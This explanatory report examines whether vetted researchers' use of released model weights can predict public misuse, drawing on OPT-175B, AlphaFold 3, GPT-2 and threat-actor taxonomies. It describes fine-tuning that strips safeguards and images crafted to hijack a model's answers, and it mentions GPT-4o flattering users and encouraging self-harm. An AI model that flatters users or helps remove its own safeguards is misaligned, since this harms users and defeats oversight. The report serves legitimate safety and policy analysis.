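# What vetted researchers' use of model weights can reveal about public misuse

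## Research-only access to model weights and the question it is meant to answer

In research-only access, a developer gives copies of an artificial intelligence model only to researchers it has approved. Some developers later publish the model, and others never do. Part of the appeal is that a small group of known users might discover whether the model can help people do harm before everyone has a copy. It is harder to say how much these researchers can learn about what the public would do with the model, and this depends partly on what they receive.

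Vetted researchers receive the model's weights, the very large set of numbers it uses to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. The weights hold what the model learned in training, according to *Background*, a chapter of a 2024 report on open models by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). After training, the weights are files, and anyone who has them and strong enough computers can run the model without the developer.

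People who have a model's weights can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. This takes far less skill, money and computing power than building a model from nothing. People use it to add a language or a specialist subject. It can also remove safeguards, meaning the training or filters intended to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. A filter is usually a separate program that checks the model's inputs and outputs, so someone running a private copy can leave it off. Refusals learned in training are stored in the weights and take some work to remove. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that designers can only hope to make this laborious.

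A developer can withdraw a chatbot, but it cannot recall a model after an open release, in which it publishes the weights for anyone to download. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. A website can delete its copy, but people who already have one can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no central party can shut down.

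Once people have their own copies of the weights, the developer also can't see how they use the model. Under hosted access, where the model stays on the developer's servers and users send it requests, the developer can check who its customers are, keep logs and close accounts. NTIA concludes from this that, because researchers mostly study models that have already been released, the evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only after its release. A research-only stage is one attempt to get some of that evidence earlier.

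### How a research-only stage works

In 2022, Meta gave research-only access to the 175 billion weights of its language model OPT-175B. In *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, Meta AI invited applications from academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories, under a non-commercial licence intended in part to "prevent misuse". Less than three months later, Meta (2022) reported that it had received more than 4,500 requests and granted access to 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industry laboratories. Applicants moved up the queue if they linked to earlier publications, wrote from an academic or laboratory email address and described their plans in detail. Meta checked each form by hand before sending a download link.

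Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022) allowed non-commercial research and ruled out military, surveillance and biometric uses. It also forbade licensees to "circumvent or remove any security or protection" that Meta used with the software. Read literally, this clause could bar a researcher from removing safeguards to see what the model does without them, which is among the more informative uses of weights. Meta could end the licence at any time, but doing so would not delete the licensee's copy of the weights. The agreement required licensees to notify Meta of legal claims but not to report their findings.

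A current scheme covers AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of biological molecules. On Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* request form, applicants give their name, country, work email address and a website that confirms their organisation exists. Only non-commercial organisations qualify, and Google grants access at its sole discretion. Approved users may not do commercial work with the model, train a similar predictor on its output, or share the weights outside their organisation. They may share the weights within it, so one approval can cover many users. A guide from Boston University shows that the form includes a question about this internal sharing, for instance on a shared computing cluster.

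Google keeps the form and a time-stamped record of the download, and puts a unique identifier in each file. If a copy surfaced on a public site, Google could use the identifier to trace it to the original request, but not to find out what anyone had done with the model. A developer is in roughly the same position in any research-only stage once the files have left its servers. It knows who requested them and when they were downloaded, but the prompts, outputs and fine-tuning runs stay on the researchers' machines, so it learns only what the researchers choose to publish or report.

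Developers often call model downloads "gated", but the term doesn't always mean that users are vetted. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the default gate on the Hub, the best-known public library of models, admits any user who agrees to share contact details. Vetting starts only when the model's owner switches on manual review.

### Who has the model, and who can watch

A developer can learn about misuse by watching it only if people who would misuse the model have access to it and the developer can see what they do. Vetting users makes the first condition less likely to hold, and handing over weights makes the second less likely. Access can be vetted or public, and the model can be hosted or its weights handed over, which gives four arrangements. Anthropic's Project Glasswing combined vetting with hosted access. It gave a small group of trusted organisations early use of Claude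 Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to help them prepare their defences. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* uses this example in its case for releasing models in stages.

| | Hosted access (developer can watch use) | Weights (developer cannot watch use) |
|---|---|---|
| **Vetted users** | Few malicious users, and a view of what everyone does. Example: Project Glasswing | Few malicious users, and no view of use. Examples: OPT-175B, AlphaFold 3 |
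| **The public** | Malicious users among the rest, and a view of what they do. Example: GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Malicious users among the rest, and no view of use. Example: gpt-oss-120b |

Research-only release of weights is the only access arrangement that both excludes malicious users and leaves the developer unable to see how the model is used. The exclusion is imperfect, since an approved user may turn out to have bad intentions and weights can leak, as those of Meta's LLaMA did in 2023. Still, a developer that wanted to observe misuse would be unlikely to choose this arrangement. Developers would choose it to allow deeper study of the model. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, note that some research, such as the study of a model's inner workings, often requires the weights.

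### Three questions inside "is it safe to release?"

Someone who asks whether a model is safe to release is usually asking several things at once, and the answers come from different places.

Competent testers can often establish in a laboratory whether a model can do a harmful task. The Chinese developer Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that it did so because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. According to Z.ai, the model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, up from 24.4 for the previous version. These scores measure the model's ability and would be the same if no criminal ever downloaded it.

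*Can its safeguards be removed?* This question is also about the model, but when the weights are available, the useful answer is how much data, computing time and skill removal takes. The possibility of removal also changes how testers should assess the model's ability. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai itself, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should judge an open model by the most a well-resourced group could get out of it through fine-tuning, more than by how it behaves as released.

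Whether people will try to misuse a model, and whether they will succeed, depends on how many threat actors (people or groups who might misuse a model) want to cause the harm, what they can already do, and whether the model supplies what they lack. Cost also matters. Solaiman and colleagues put the hardware for running one large open model, Llama 3.1 405B, at no less than $200,000 up front, although renting is often easier. Defences matter too. For example, a model's advice on ordering dangerous DNA is less useful to an attacker where suppliers must check every order.

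Tse and colleagues sort threat actors into four tiers, from ordinary users who rely on published tricks to groups with resources comparable to a developer's, and stress that the tiers also help one another. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result, which an ordinary user then only needs to download. Researchers who comply with terms like AlphaFold 3's, which forbid sharing outside the organisation, will not publish a stripped copy. A research-only stage may therefore show that stripping the safeguards takes few resources, but provide little evidence of how widely a stripped copy would spread.

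Firm evidence that a model cannot do a harmful task would settle the matter for that task, but evidence that it can, and that its safeguards can be defeated, leaves open what people would do with it. Each finding also needs a comparison, because the relevant risk for a release decision is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater with open weights than without them, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation. The agency adds that the existence of other unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another.

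### What advocates expect of staging

In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step, and one step can be to give the weights only to researchers. NTIA says staging leaves room for safety research and lets the risks of one step "become apparent" before the developer takes the next. It lists access to weights for vetted researchers as an example of a restricted arrangement. Such research can test what the model is able to do and how well its safeguards work. But a risk that depends on what people will try to do with the model becomes apparent only if someone at that stage tries it and someone else notices. The steps also have to be far enough apart. NTIA quotes an estimate that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 two weeks after launch.

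Casper and colleagues argue more specifically that a developer that increases access gradually can monitor for unexpected uses, study potential harms and revise its safeguards before the last step. This expectation bears most directly on public misuse, because unexpected uses are part of the question of what people will try. It is reasonable for the methods they examine in detail, because the developer retains some control in all of them. In split deployment, for example, part of the model runs on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server. Casper and colleagues say that users cannot run the full model on their own under such arrangements, which they treat as intermediate steps that make monitoring possible. They also suggest that a developer using a hosted fine-tuning service to prepare for open release would typically leave customers' training data unrestricted to see more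 realistic misuse. These arguments do not carry over to a complete set of weights on a university's computers, where only the researcher monitors use.

The two policy proposals that recommend researcher-only downloads set a more modest goal for them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, would reserve such downloads for models that exceed a safety threshold but offer clear scientific benefit. It cites as precedents dbGaP and the UK Biobank, research collections that release sensitive data only to trusted users who meet security standards. For wider use, it suggests sandboxes, closed environments for working with a model without touching its weights. The aim is to allow research while limiting exposure. If this works, the public has no chance to misuse the weights during this stage, which is good for safety but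 means the developer learns nothing about what the public would try. The report also warns against treating the absence so far of widespread catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety.

Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones by risk. For the yellow zone, where risk is tolerable only with extra precautions, their options include staged release, access for vetted researchers and auditors, and controlled downloads for approved users. They expect these channels to preserve outside scrutiny, which helps answer the questions about a model's abilities and safeguards. They also expect staged release to let developers and defenders monitor uptake at each step, though download counts reveal little about how people use a model. In their worked example, GLM-5.3, vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings, wider hosted access followed, and the weights were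 released once safety evaluations and release preparations were complete. This account comes partly from the developer, and the evidence it gives for releasing the weights concerns the model rather than how people used it.

Even on the question of what a model can do, a stage of limited release can reveal only what the selected users think to look for. Solaiman and colleagues agree that staged release can help developers understand threats, but they warn that picking the right users is difficult and that a developer who selects them by priority fields of expertise may miss unforeseen contributions.

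## How vetted researchers differ from malicious users

When a developer vets applicants by their affiliations and publications, the people it approves are unlike the general public, and especially unlike the few members of the public who want to cause harm. The available evidence suggests that researchers try different things from malicious users, have different skills and don't always tell the developer what happened, which limits what their use can reveal about public misuse. These differences may not all lead the developer to underestimate misuse, since researchers are often better at machine learning than malicious users.

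### What each group wants from a model

The most detailed count of what researchers do with weights is *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It covers eight families of open language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3. For each family, Miller and colleagues reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers that named it in the title or abstract, 557 papers in all. In 258 of these (242 without duplicates), the researchers used a model in a way that required its weights. The shares below add up to more than 100% because many papers used several techniques.

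| Technique | What researchers do | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Adapt a model to a task or subject | 67% |
| Examination | Study its weights and inner workings | 27% |
| Compression | Make it smaller or cheaper to run | 27% |
| Modification | Change it in other ways, for example to handle longer texts | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | Broaden its general knowledge with large amounts of text | 8% |
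| Combination | Merge models, or link a text model to an image model | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measure how it runs on different machines | 1% |

Much of this work makes models more useful. Of the 174 papers that involved fine-tuning, 149 introduced new data, such as Chinese vocabulary, mathematics problems or chemistry questions. Universities contributed to 87% of the papers and companies to 50%, often together.

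Some of the researchers attacked models. One team used its access to a model's internals to craft images that controlled the model's answers more than 80% of the time, and one type of image broke the model's safeguards. A team in Singapore instead located the layers of a model that mattered most for safety and edited them so that the model would resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safeguards.

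The study can't show how common such work is, because Miller and colleagues recorded techniques, not purposes. They would count fine-tuning a model to diagnose skin disease and fine-tuning it to stop refusing requests under the same heading. They also left out papers in which researchers only prompted an open model, because prompting doesn't require weights, though it is probably how most malicious users would use one. They could count only published work on models that anyone could download, and people who apply for restricted access may have other interests. Even so, a developer that shares weights without requesting particular research should probably expect most papers to be about making models better, smaller and easier to understand, and a minority to be about misuse.

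In 2019, OpenAI shared GPT-2, a text-writing model, with outside researchers. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists four partners. Cornell University studied how easily people fall for machine-written disinformation, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could detect the model's text. Only the Middlebury Institute of International Studies set out to examine how malicious users, specifically terrorists and extremists online, could use the model. The other three subjects were also useful to a developer worried about harm, but studying them did not require anyone to think through a malicious user's plans.

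Even researchers who study misuse usually aim for a publishable demonstration, which has to be new and reproducible. An attack that works 80% of the time is a strong result. A fraudster using the same attack also has to find victims, collect the money and avoid the police, repeatedly and at a profit. The 20% failure rate may matter little to a spammer but ruin someone whose first failure would alert the authorities.

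Solaiman and colleagues saw people on online forums discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing (messages or websites that trick people into giving up passwords or money). They judged that the model still needed a lot of human supervision to produce convincing template messages consistently. A researcher could have shown the risk with one good message, but a spammer would have needed thousands that nobody had to check. Models have improved enormously since then, but a single good output is still weaker evidence of the risk of misuse than consistently good output.

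Unlike researchers, malicious users also don't have to be original, so they can reuse old tricks that still work. Showing that a new model can write an ordinary scam letter would do little for most academics' careers, so researchers are likely to neglect the dullest kinds of misuse, which may also be among the most common.

### Attacks in papers and attacks in practice

Security researchers were debating the gap between researchers and malicious users before the current generation of chatbots. Many of the attacks in their papers rely on gradients, calculations that show how a small change to each part of an input would alter a model's output. An attacker can use them to find the smallest change that will fool the model. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) asked whether anyone outside research attacks models this way.

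A research team first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients. A cybersecurity company then gave the team data from its live phishing detector, which in July 2022 could not confidently classify some 9,000 web pages. The team checked these pages by hand and found that the vast majority were simply unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, which the team examined more closely, it found evasion techniques that had been around for decades.

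This evidence is suggestive, but the sample contained pages the detector was unsure about. It would therefore have left out the most successful attacks, those that fooled the detector completely. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't yet prove the claim in their title. They have better support for a more modest conclusion, that attackers often succeed with simple tactics and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against the academic attacks.

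Their review of the research literature helps to explain the gap. Of 1,549 papers accepted at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 88 concerned attacks on machine-learning systems or defences against them. Only three of the 88 gave any cost in money, and none counted the human effort involved. Researchers usually measured how demanding an attack was by the number of queries, or inputs the attacker has to try on the system.

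A 2021 contest shows how misleading query counts can be. Contestants had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. A criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-place team's method. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

Researchers also tend to attack a model by itself, whereas real attackers also face the defenses around it. Facebook's spam filter, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, has several layers that mix machine learning with other checks, and a spammer has to get past all of them. Outsiders can rarely obtain a complete system like this to test. Similarly, researchers who receive a language model's weights can study the model in great depth, but the weights don't include the outside safeguards a malicious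 user may face, such as a bank's fraud checks or a laboratory supplier's questions.

The finding about gradients doesn't transfer directly to open models, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can compute its gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, explains that gradient-based attacks are impractical in that setting because a real attacker can't see the gradients of a system that someone else is running, and simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are easier. An open release would therefore remove one reason attackers have avoided academic methods. They would still have an easier option, since someone who can get what they want by rewording a prompt doesn't need gradients.

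### Skills and resources

"Malicious users" covers people with very different abilities, so a comparison with researchers has to specify which ones. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) proposes doing this by describing a threat actor with six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. Zhang derived them from earlier work on terrorism, biological weapons and cybercrime.

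*Technical sophistication* is the ability to work with AI models, ranked in five tiers. People in the lowest tier enter prompts into existing products. Those in the second run their own copy of a model, those in the third build software around it, and those in the fourth change its weights. People in the fifth extend what the field thought possible.

*Prior domain knowledge* is what someone already knows about the harmful subject, such as microbiology or hacking, without help from AI. Its upper tiers require tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and can't easily pick up from instructions. Zhang thinks prior domain knowledge determines the kind of help a model can give. The model can fill gaps for a novice, but an expert would use it more as a collaborator.

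*Organisational capacity* ranges from one to four people doing everything themselves to an institution of a hundred or more that keeps its knowledge when members leave. *Operational infrastructure* ranges from resources anyone can get, through restricted ones such as a university laboratory and then facilities the actor controls, to large permanent facilities. *Financial capacity* ranges from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and *time horizon* from less than a day to more than six months, including preparation.

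Zhang works through two malicious examples: a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who acts alone and has access to a shared university laboratory, and a criminal group of five people who want quick money. Zhang does not place a legitimate laboratory on the scale, but the tier descriptions are specific enough for a rough estimate. The table gives one for a university group that specialises in machine learning.

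| Attribute | University machine-learning group (estimate) | Radicalised graduate researcher (Zhang) | Criminal group (Zhang) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Tier 4: changes weights | Tier 2: runs its own copy | Tier 3: builds software around models |
| Prior domain knowledge | Tiers 1–2: little or basic | Tier 3: some specific expertise | Tier 2: knows the concepts |
| Organisational capacity | Tier 2: small group with a leader | Tier 1: alone | Tier 2: five people, informal leader |
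| Operational infrastructure | Tier 2: the university's equipment | Tier 2: shared university laboratory | Tier 3: purpose-built or self-controlled |
| Financial capacity | Tiers 2–3: $1,000 to $1 million | Tier 1: under $1,000 | Tier 3: $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time horizon | Tiers 4–5 for a project, much less for a single test | Tier 4: one to six months | Tier 2: one day to a week |

The university group knows more about machine learning than either malicious actor. It could remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning, which neither of them could do without relying on someone else's work. If the harmful subject is biology, the graduate researcher knows more about it than the university group. A virology laboratory would know more biology than the graduate researcher, but would probably lack the university group's advantage in machine learning. A vetting scheme that admits both kinds of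 laboratory gets both kinds of knowledge, though not necessarily within one team.

Malicious users may have less money than vetted researchers, or far more. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. Many university projects have larger budgets. But the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent the equivalent of about $69 million on making the nerve agent sarin, far more than a typical research group could spend on testing a model.

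Patience is harder to compare. A research project may last a year, but its members might spend only an afternoon on any one harmful task. Zhang warns that short tests can underestimate real adversaries, because participants spend the first part of a session finding their way around. In the figures from the security company Mandiant that Zhang uses to set the tiers, intruders in 2025 had typically been inside a network for 14 days before anyone detected them, and about 12% had been there for more than six months. But some attackers, like the criminals in Zhang's example, want their money within the week. Researchers are therefore a poor guide to the most determined attackers, but they are not obviously less patient than the average thief.

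The larger difference is practical. A university laboratory works in view of colleagues and can use restricted equipment only as long as the university allows it. The criminals Zhang describes have commercially available hacking tools and rented infrastructure. They begin with little knowledge of any particular target, and Zhang expects them to use a model to research one. A laboratory testing a model usually has no target, so it doesn't have to find out which company is badly defended or what will make an employee open an attachment, and it may not discover whether the model helps with those steps.

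Zhang's two actors are hypothetical, and nobody has yet shown that the tiers predict who succeeds in causing harm. The scheme is still useful because it shows differences between the actors that describing both as "moderately capable" would hide. Zhang concludes that a test meant to represent the microbiologist should use people with real expertise and concentrate on planning, whereas a test for the criminal group should run over several sessions and check whether the model supplies knowledge the group lacks.

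### How developers describe the people they worry about

Developers' published policies are often no more precise than that. Zhang collected the safety policies of the twelve leading developers that had published one by April 2026 and copied out every description of a threat actor who might misuse a model for hacking or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The small company Magic gave the fullest account of a malicious actor. The actor in its policy has the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate and spends three months and $1 million on computing. Amazon describes a "moderately skilled" hacker as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the subject. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors" and Microsoft to a "low-skilled actor", terms that don't specify how much money or skill is involved. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no particular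 actor in either area.

This vagueness makes it hard to tell whether a group of researchers resembles the people a developer is worried about. It also affects how researchers should run their tests. Zhang gives the example of whether to count a model as capable if it succeeds once in five attempts or once in a hundred. The answer depends on how many attempts the imagined attacker could make, which a label like "low-skilled" doesn't specify.

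Zhang adds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely said nothing in public about the threat actors they have in mind, although they have the least control after release. The four tiers that Tse and colleagues drew up with Z.ai are an exception. A developer could improve on this with little effort by writing a few threat-actor profiles before a research-only stage begins, then checking which ones its approved researchers can plausibly imitate.

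### What researchers have reason to report

Malicious users have good reason to hide what they do. When OpenAI monitored online forums for signs that people were misusing GPT-2, it could follow discussions among less skilled actors, but it found the most skilled of its three tiers of actors, which includes state-backed groups, notoriously difficult to monitor. Vetted researchers, by contrast, can report what they find to the developer, which can make reporting a condition of access.

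OpenAI restricted how its partners could use GPT-2. According to Solaiman and colleagues' summary of the partnership agreement, a partner could use the model only for internal research on language processing, and only for purposes listed in an appendix written for that partner. The partner could not share the model or use it commercially. It had to update OpenAI on its research every four weeks and, at the end of the evaluation period, submit a written report on its work and main scientific discoveries.

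The agreement also required a partner to send OpenAI its manuscript for a safety review 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. The partner could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The partner's liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was significantly limited. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice.

These terms gave OpenAI much more information than Meta later secured for OPT-175B, whose licence required no reports of findings. Regular updates are particularly useful because they can reach the developer before its next release decision, whereas a journal article may arrive long after it. But the partners still chose what to include in their summaries of discoveries. A partner that tried twenty harmful tasks and succeeded at one could honestly report only the success, though a developer trying to judge the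 difficulty of misuse would also want to know about the nineteen failures.

The publication rule was sensible, because malicious readers can also learn from a paper that explains how to misuse a model. But the findings OpenAI could block were the ones most relevant to safety, so outsiders who judged the model by the published papers could have thought it less harmful than OpenAI did. A young academic who needs publications might also avoid topics likely to cause trouble in a safety review. Solaiman and colleagues do not report that either happened, but anyone drafting similar terms should expect both risks.

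Academic publishing creates the opposite bias, towards successful demonstrations. Journals and conferences reward new and striking results, so a researcher who breaks a model's safeguards has something to publish, while one who tries for a month and fails may not. Citations add to the reward. In the CSET study, a 2021 paper on a more efficient alternative to fine-tuning had more than 4,000. A developer's safety review may hold back some successful demonstrations, but there is no reason to think that the two effects cancel out.

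Researchers also risk losing access and being held liable for leaks. Under the GPT-2 agreement, OpenAI could end a partner's access without alleging any fault, and a laboratory that hopes to receive the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Unlimited liability encourages a partner to guard the weights carefully, but it may also make a partner that discovers a leak hesitate to admit it before speaking to a lawyer.

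Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), 34 authors from fields including software security, machine learning and law, want developers to remove some of these obstacles. They argue in *Position: In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that the arrangements for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI lag far behind those in software security, where outsiders can often follow an established procedure. They propose standard report forms and rules of engagement, so that researchers know in advance what they may do.

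They also want developers to adopt disclosure programmes with legal safe harbours, which are promises that protect researchers from legal action over their testing. A safe harbour would be particularly useful where a research licence, like Meta's for OPT-175B, could be read as forbidding researchers to remove safeguards. In a talk on the proposals, Longpre also suggested paying researchers who find flaws, as software companies already do. Payment would give researchers a reason to report problems that are too ordinary to publish, but if it covered only flaws, they would still have no reason to report tests that found none.

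Longpre and colleagues also call for shared infrastructure to pass flaw reports to everyone affected, because jailbreaks and other flaws can transfer from one company's system to another's. Under a private agreement like the one for GPT-2, a partner that reports only to the developer that gave it access may leave other developers exposed to the same flaw. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, which presents the paper, Longpre and Appel (2025) ask developers to invest in what independent researchers need. This is expert judgement, and it is better evidence that reporting channels are poor than of how many findings go unreported.

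### Where the two groups overlap

This distinction is arguably too sharp, because some vetted researchers are malicious and others understand malicious people very well. Checks like Meta's and Google's can confirm that an applicant belongs to a real institution, but reveal little about the applicant's intentions. Zhang's radicalised microbiologist could plausibly pass them, or use a copy of the weights that a colleague had legitimately obtained. Honest institutions also have dishonest or careless members, and weights can leak, as LLaMA's did.

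Malicious insiders are a real risk, but they add very little to what a developer learns about misuse. Such a person would file uninformative updates or none, and the developer could not monitor how the weights were used on the insider's machine or, after a leak, on anyone else's. So real misuse can occur during a research-only stage without producing any evidence of it.

Researchers who know malicious communities from the outside can use that knowledge in their tests and have no reason to hide the results. For example, researchers at Middlebury's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism assembled four collections of extremist writing for their work on GPT-2. The collections included the manifestos of five white supremacist attackers, several years of speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, and 22 issues of an anarchist magazine. The researchers then fine-tuned a version of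 the model on each collection.

The Middlebury researchers' knowledge of extremists also shaped what they tested for. They observed that extremists often try to flood the conversations under popular videos and forum posts, where a comment has to fit the ideology but only loosely fit the topic. The team therefore tested whether GPT-2 could produce varied text with a consistent ideology, which is much closer to what a propagandist would want than an accurate, well-argued essay. A machine-learning group without this background might have tested whether the model could write such an essay, and been reassured by its mistakes.

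In the contest to evade a phishing detector, two of the top three teams relied on knowledge of phishing alone. Developers can therefore narrow the gap in knowledge between vetted researchers and malicious users by approving people who study fraud, terrorism or cybercrime professionally, alongside machine learning specialists. This doesn't narrow the gap in motive. The Middlebury researchers could describe what a recruiter would want from GPT-2, but they weren't trying to recruit anyone and had no reason to continue once they had enough material for their report.

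## What can be inferred when researchers find harm, and when they find none

At the end of a research-only stage, a developer has to forecast public misuse from what a few hundred researchers found or failed to find. A demonstration of harm and a few uneventful months are evidence about different things, rather than opposite answers to one question. Simple arithmetic shows how far each should change the forecast.

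### The factors behind expected harm

The harm a developer should expect from misuse, on average, is the product of four numbers:

**expected harm = people with access × share who attempt misuse × chance an attempt succeeds × harm per success**

Suppose a million people download a model, one in a thousand of them tries to commit fraud with it, 5% of those attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $20,000. That makes 1,000 attempts, 50 successes and $1 million in losses. These figures are invented. An error in any one of them would change the total in proportion. If one person in a hundred attempted fraud instead of one in a thousand, the losses would be $10 million.

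Researchers who test a model mainly provide evidence about the third factor, the chance that an attempt at misuse succeeds. They provide less evidence about the others. The number of people with access changes completely on the day of an open release. Few vetted researchers attempt misuse, for reasons that don't apply to the public, and the harm per success depends on victims and defences that laboratory tests usually leave out. Even for the third factor, the results apply only to people with similar skills, tools and patience to the testers.

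*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks that use nearly the same factors, but count attackers and the attempts each makes per year. For one scenario, a ransomware attack on a smaller company, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would change each factor. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about the chances of success. Murray and colleagues note that part of this gap may be an artefact, because a probability can't exceed 100% while a quantity has no upper limit. Still, a research-only stage would reduce uncertainty most about the chances of success, on which these experts already disagreed least.

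The factors also affect one another. Murray and colleagues point out that a higher success rate may attract more attackers. Researchers who find that a model makes a crime much easier therefore also learn a little about how many people will try it, but not whether that number will double or increase a hundredfold.

### What an uneventful stage is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false. All the numbers in the following example are assumed for illustration. A developer starts with a 30% estimate, called a prior, of the chance that open release would bring serious misuse. This is like having 1,000 similar models, of which 300 would bring serious misuse if released and 700 would not.

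Suppose the research-only stage ends and no researcher has misused the model. If the model is one of the 300 dangerous ones, this outcome was still 99% likely, because vetted researchers hardly ever misuse anything. If it is one of the other 700, the outcome was certain. So 297 dangerous models and 700 others would produce this outcome, and the developer should put the probability that the model is dangerous at 297 out of 997, or 29.8%. Months without misuse have lowered that probability by about 0.2 percentage points, from 30%.

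Suppose the researchers also run a capability test, which checks whether the model can do a particular harmful task, and that the test detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| What the developer learns | Dangerous models with this result (of 300) | Other models with this result (of 700) | Belief that release would bring serious misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No researcher misused the model | 297 | 700 | 29.8% |
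| The test finds no dangerous ability | 60 | 665 | 8.3% |
| The test finds a dangerous ability | 240 | 35 | 87.3% |

If a developer announces that hundreds of vetted researchers used its model without incident, the public has very little reason to feel safer, because the same would have happened with a dangerous model. Deliberately testing whether the model can be misused is more informative because dangerous and harmless models tend to produce different results. The public would have a much better reason to feel safer if the developer reported that a skilled team had spent three months trying to make the model help with a specific crime and had failed.

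### No misusers among 500 people

Five hundred honest users may still provide some evidence about the rate of misuse. Medical statisticians use the rule of three when nobody in a drug trial suffers a feared side effect. If an event happens to none of *n* people, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/*n*.

The rule comes from the chance that a sample includes no misusers. If a share *p* of the population are misusers and *n* people are chosen independently, that chance is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* sets it equal to 5% and solves for *p*, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For samples of more than about 30 people, this is very close to 3/*n*.

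With no misusers among 500 people, the upper limit on the misuse rate is 0.6%. If each download is one person, that allows for up to 6,000 misusers among a million downloads. To lower the limit to ten in a million, a developer would need 300,000 users with no misusers among them. For comparison, Meta approved 668 entities for access to OPT-175B.

Even the figure of 6,000 is too optimistic, because the rule assumes that the 500 people are a random sample of everyone who will eventually have the model. They are not, because vetting is meant to exclude people likely to misuse it. A trial that turned away anyone with a peanut allergy would similarly underestimate how many people react badly to peanuts.

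The better the vetting, the less a developer can conclude about the public from the good behaviour of the researchers it approved. Suppose a would-be misuser is only a tenth as likely as an honest person to become an approved researcher, either because misusers seldom apply or because the developer rejects them. An upper limit of 0.6% among the researchers then corresponds to an upper limit of about 5.7% among the public, or 57,000 people in a million. If a misuser is only a hundredth as likely to get in, the limit for the public is about 38%. If vetting works perfectly, the researchers would include no misusers however many there were outside, so their behaviour would set no limit for the public.

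The people in the sample must also be independent of one another. Several approved users may work at the same institution, and colleagues who share supervisors and rules are likely to behave alike, so 500 people from 20 laboratories provide less information than 500 strangers.

The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed any event that occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, how many patients took part and for how long whenever a study reports "zero events". *Missing data as data* similarly argues that a report of no burglaries is better evidence when it comes from 99% of a city's residents than from 10%, provided they are telling the truth.

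Misuse could easily go unnoticed in a research-only stage. If the developer would hear about only one misuser in ten, finding none in a random sample of 500 would put the upper limit on the share of misusers at 6% rather than 0.6%. A stage that lasts a few months also can't reveal what people will do with the weights years later.

### Why a positive result carries further

If researchers get a model to do something harmful even once, they have proved that the model has that ability, and the public will have the same weights after an open release. Other people may lack the researchers' skill, but they can copy the method once someone publishes it. A null result, in which testers find no harm or dangerous ability, could prove that the ability is absent only if the tests covered every prompt, tool and fine-tuning run that anyone might try.

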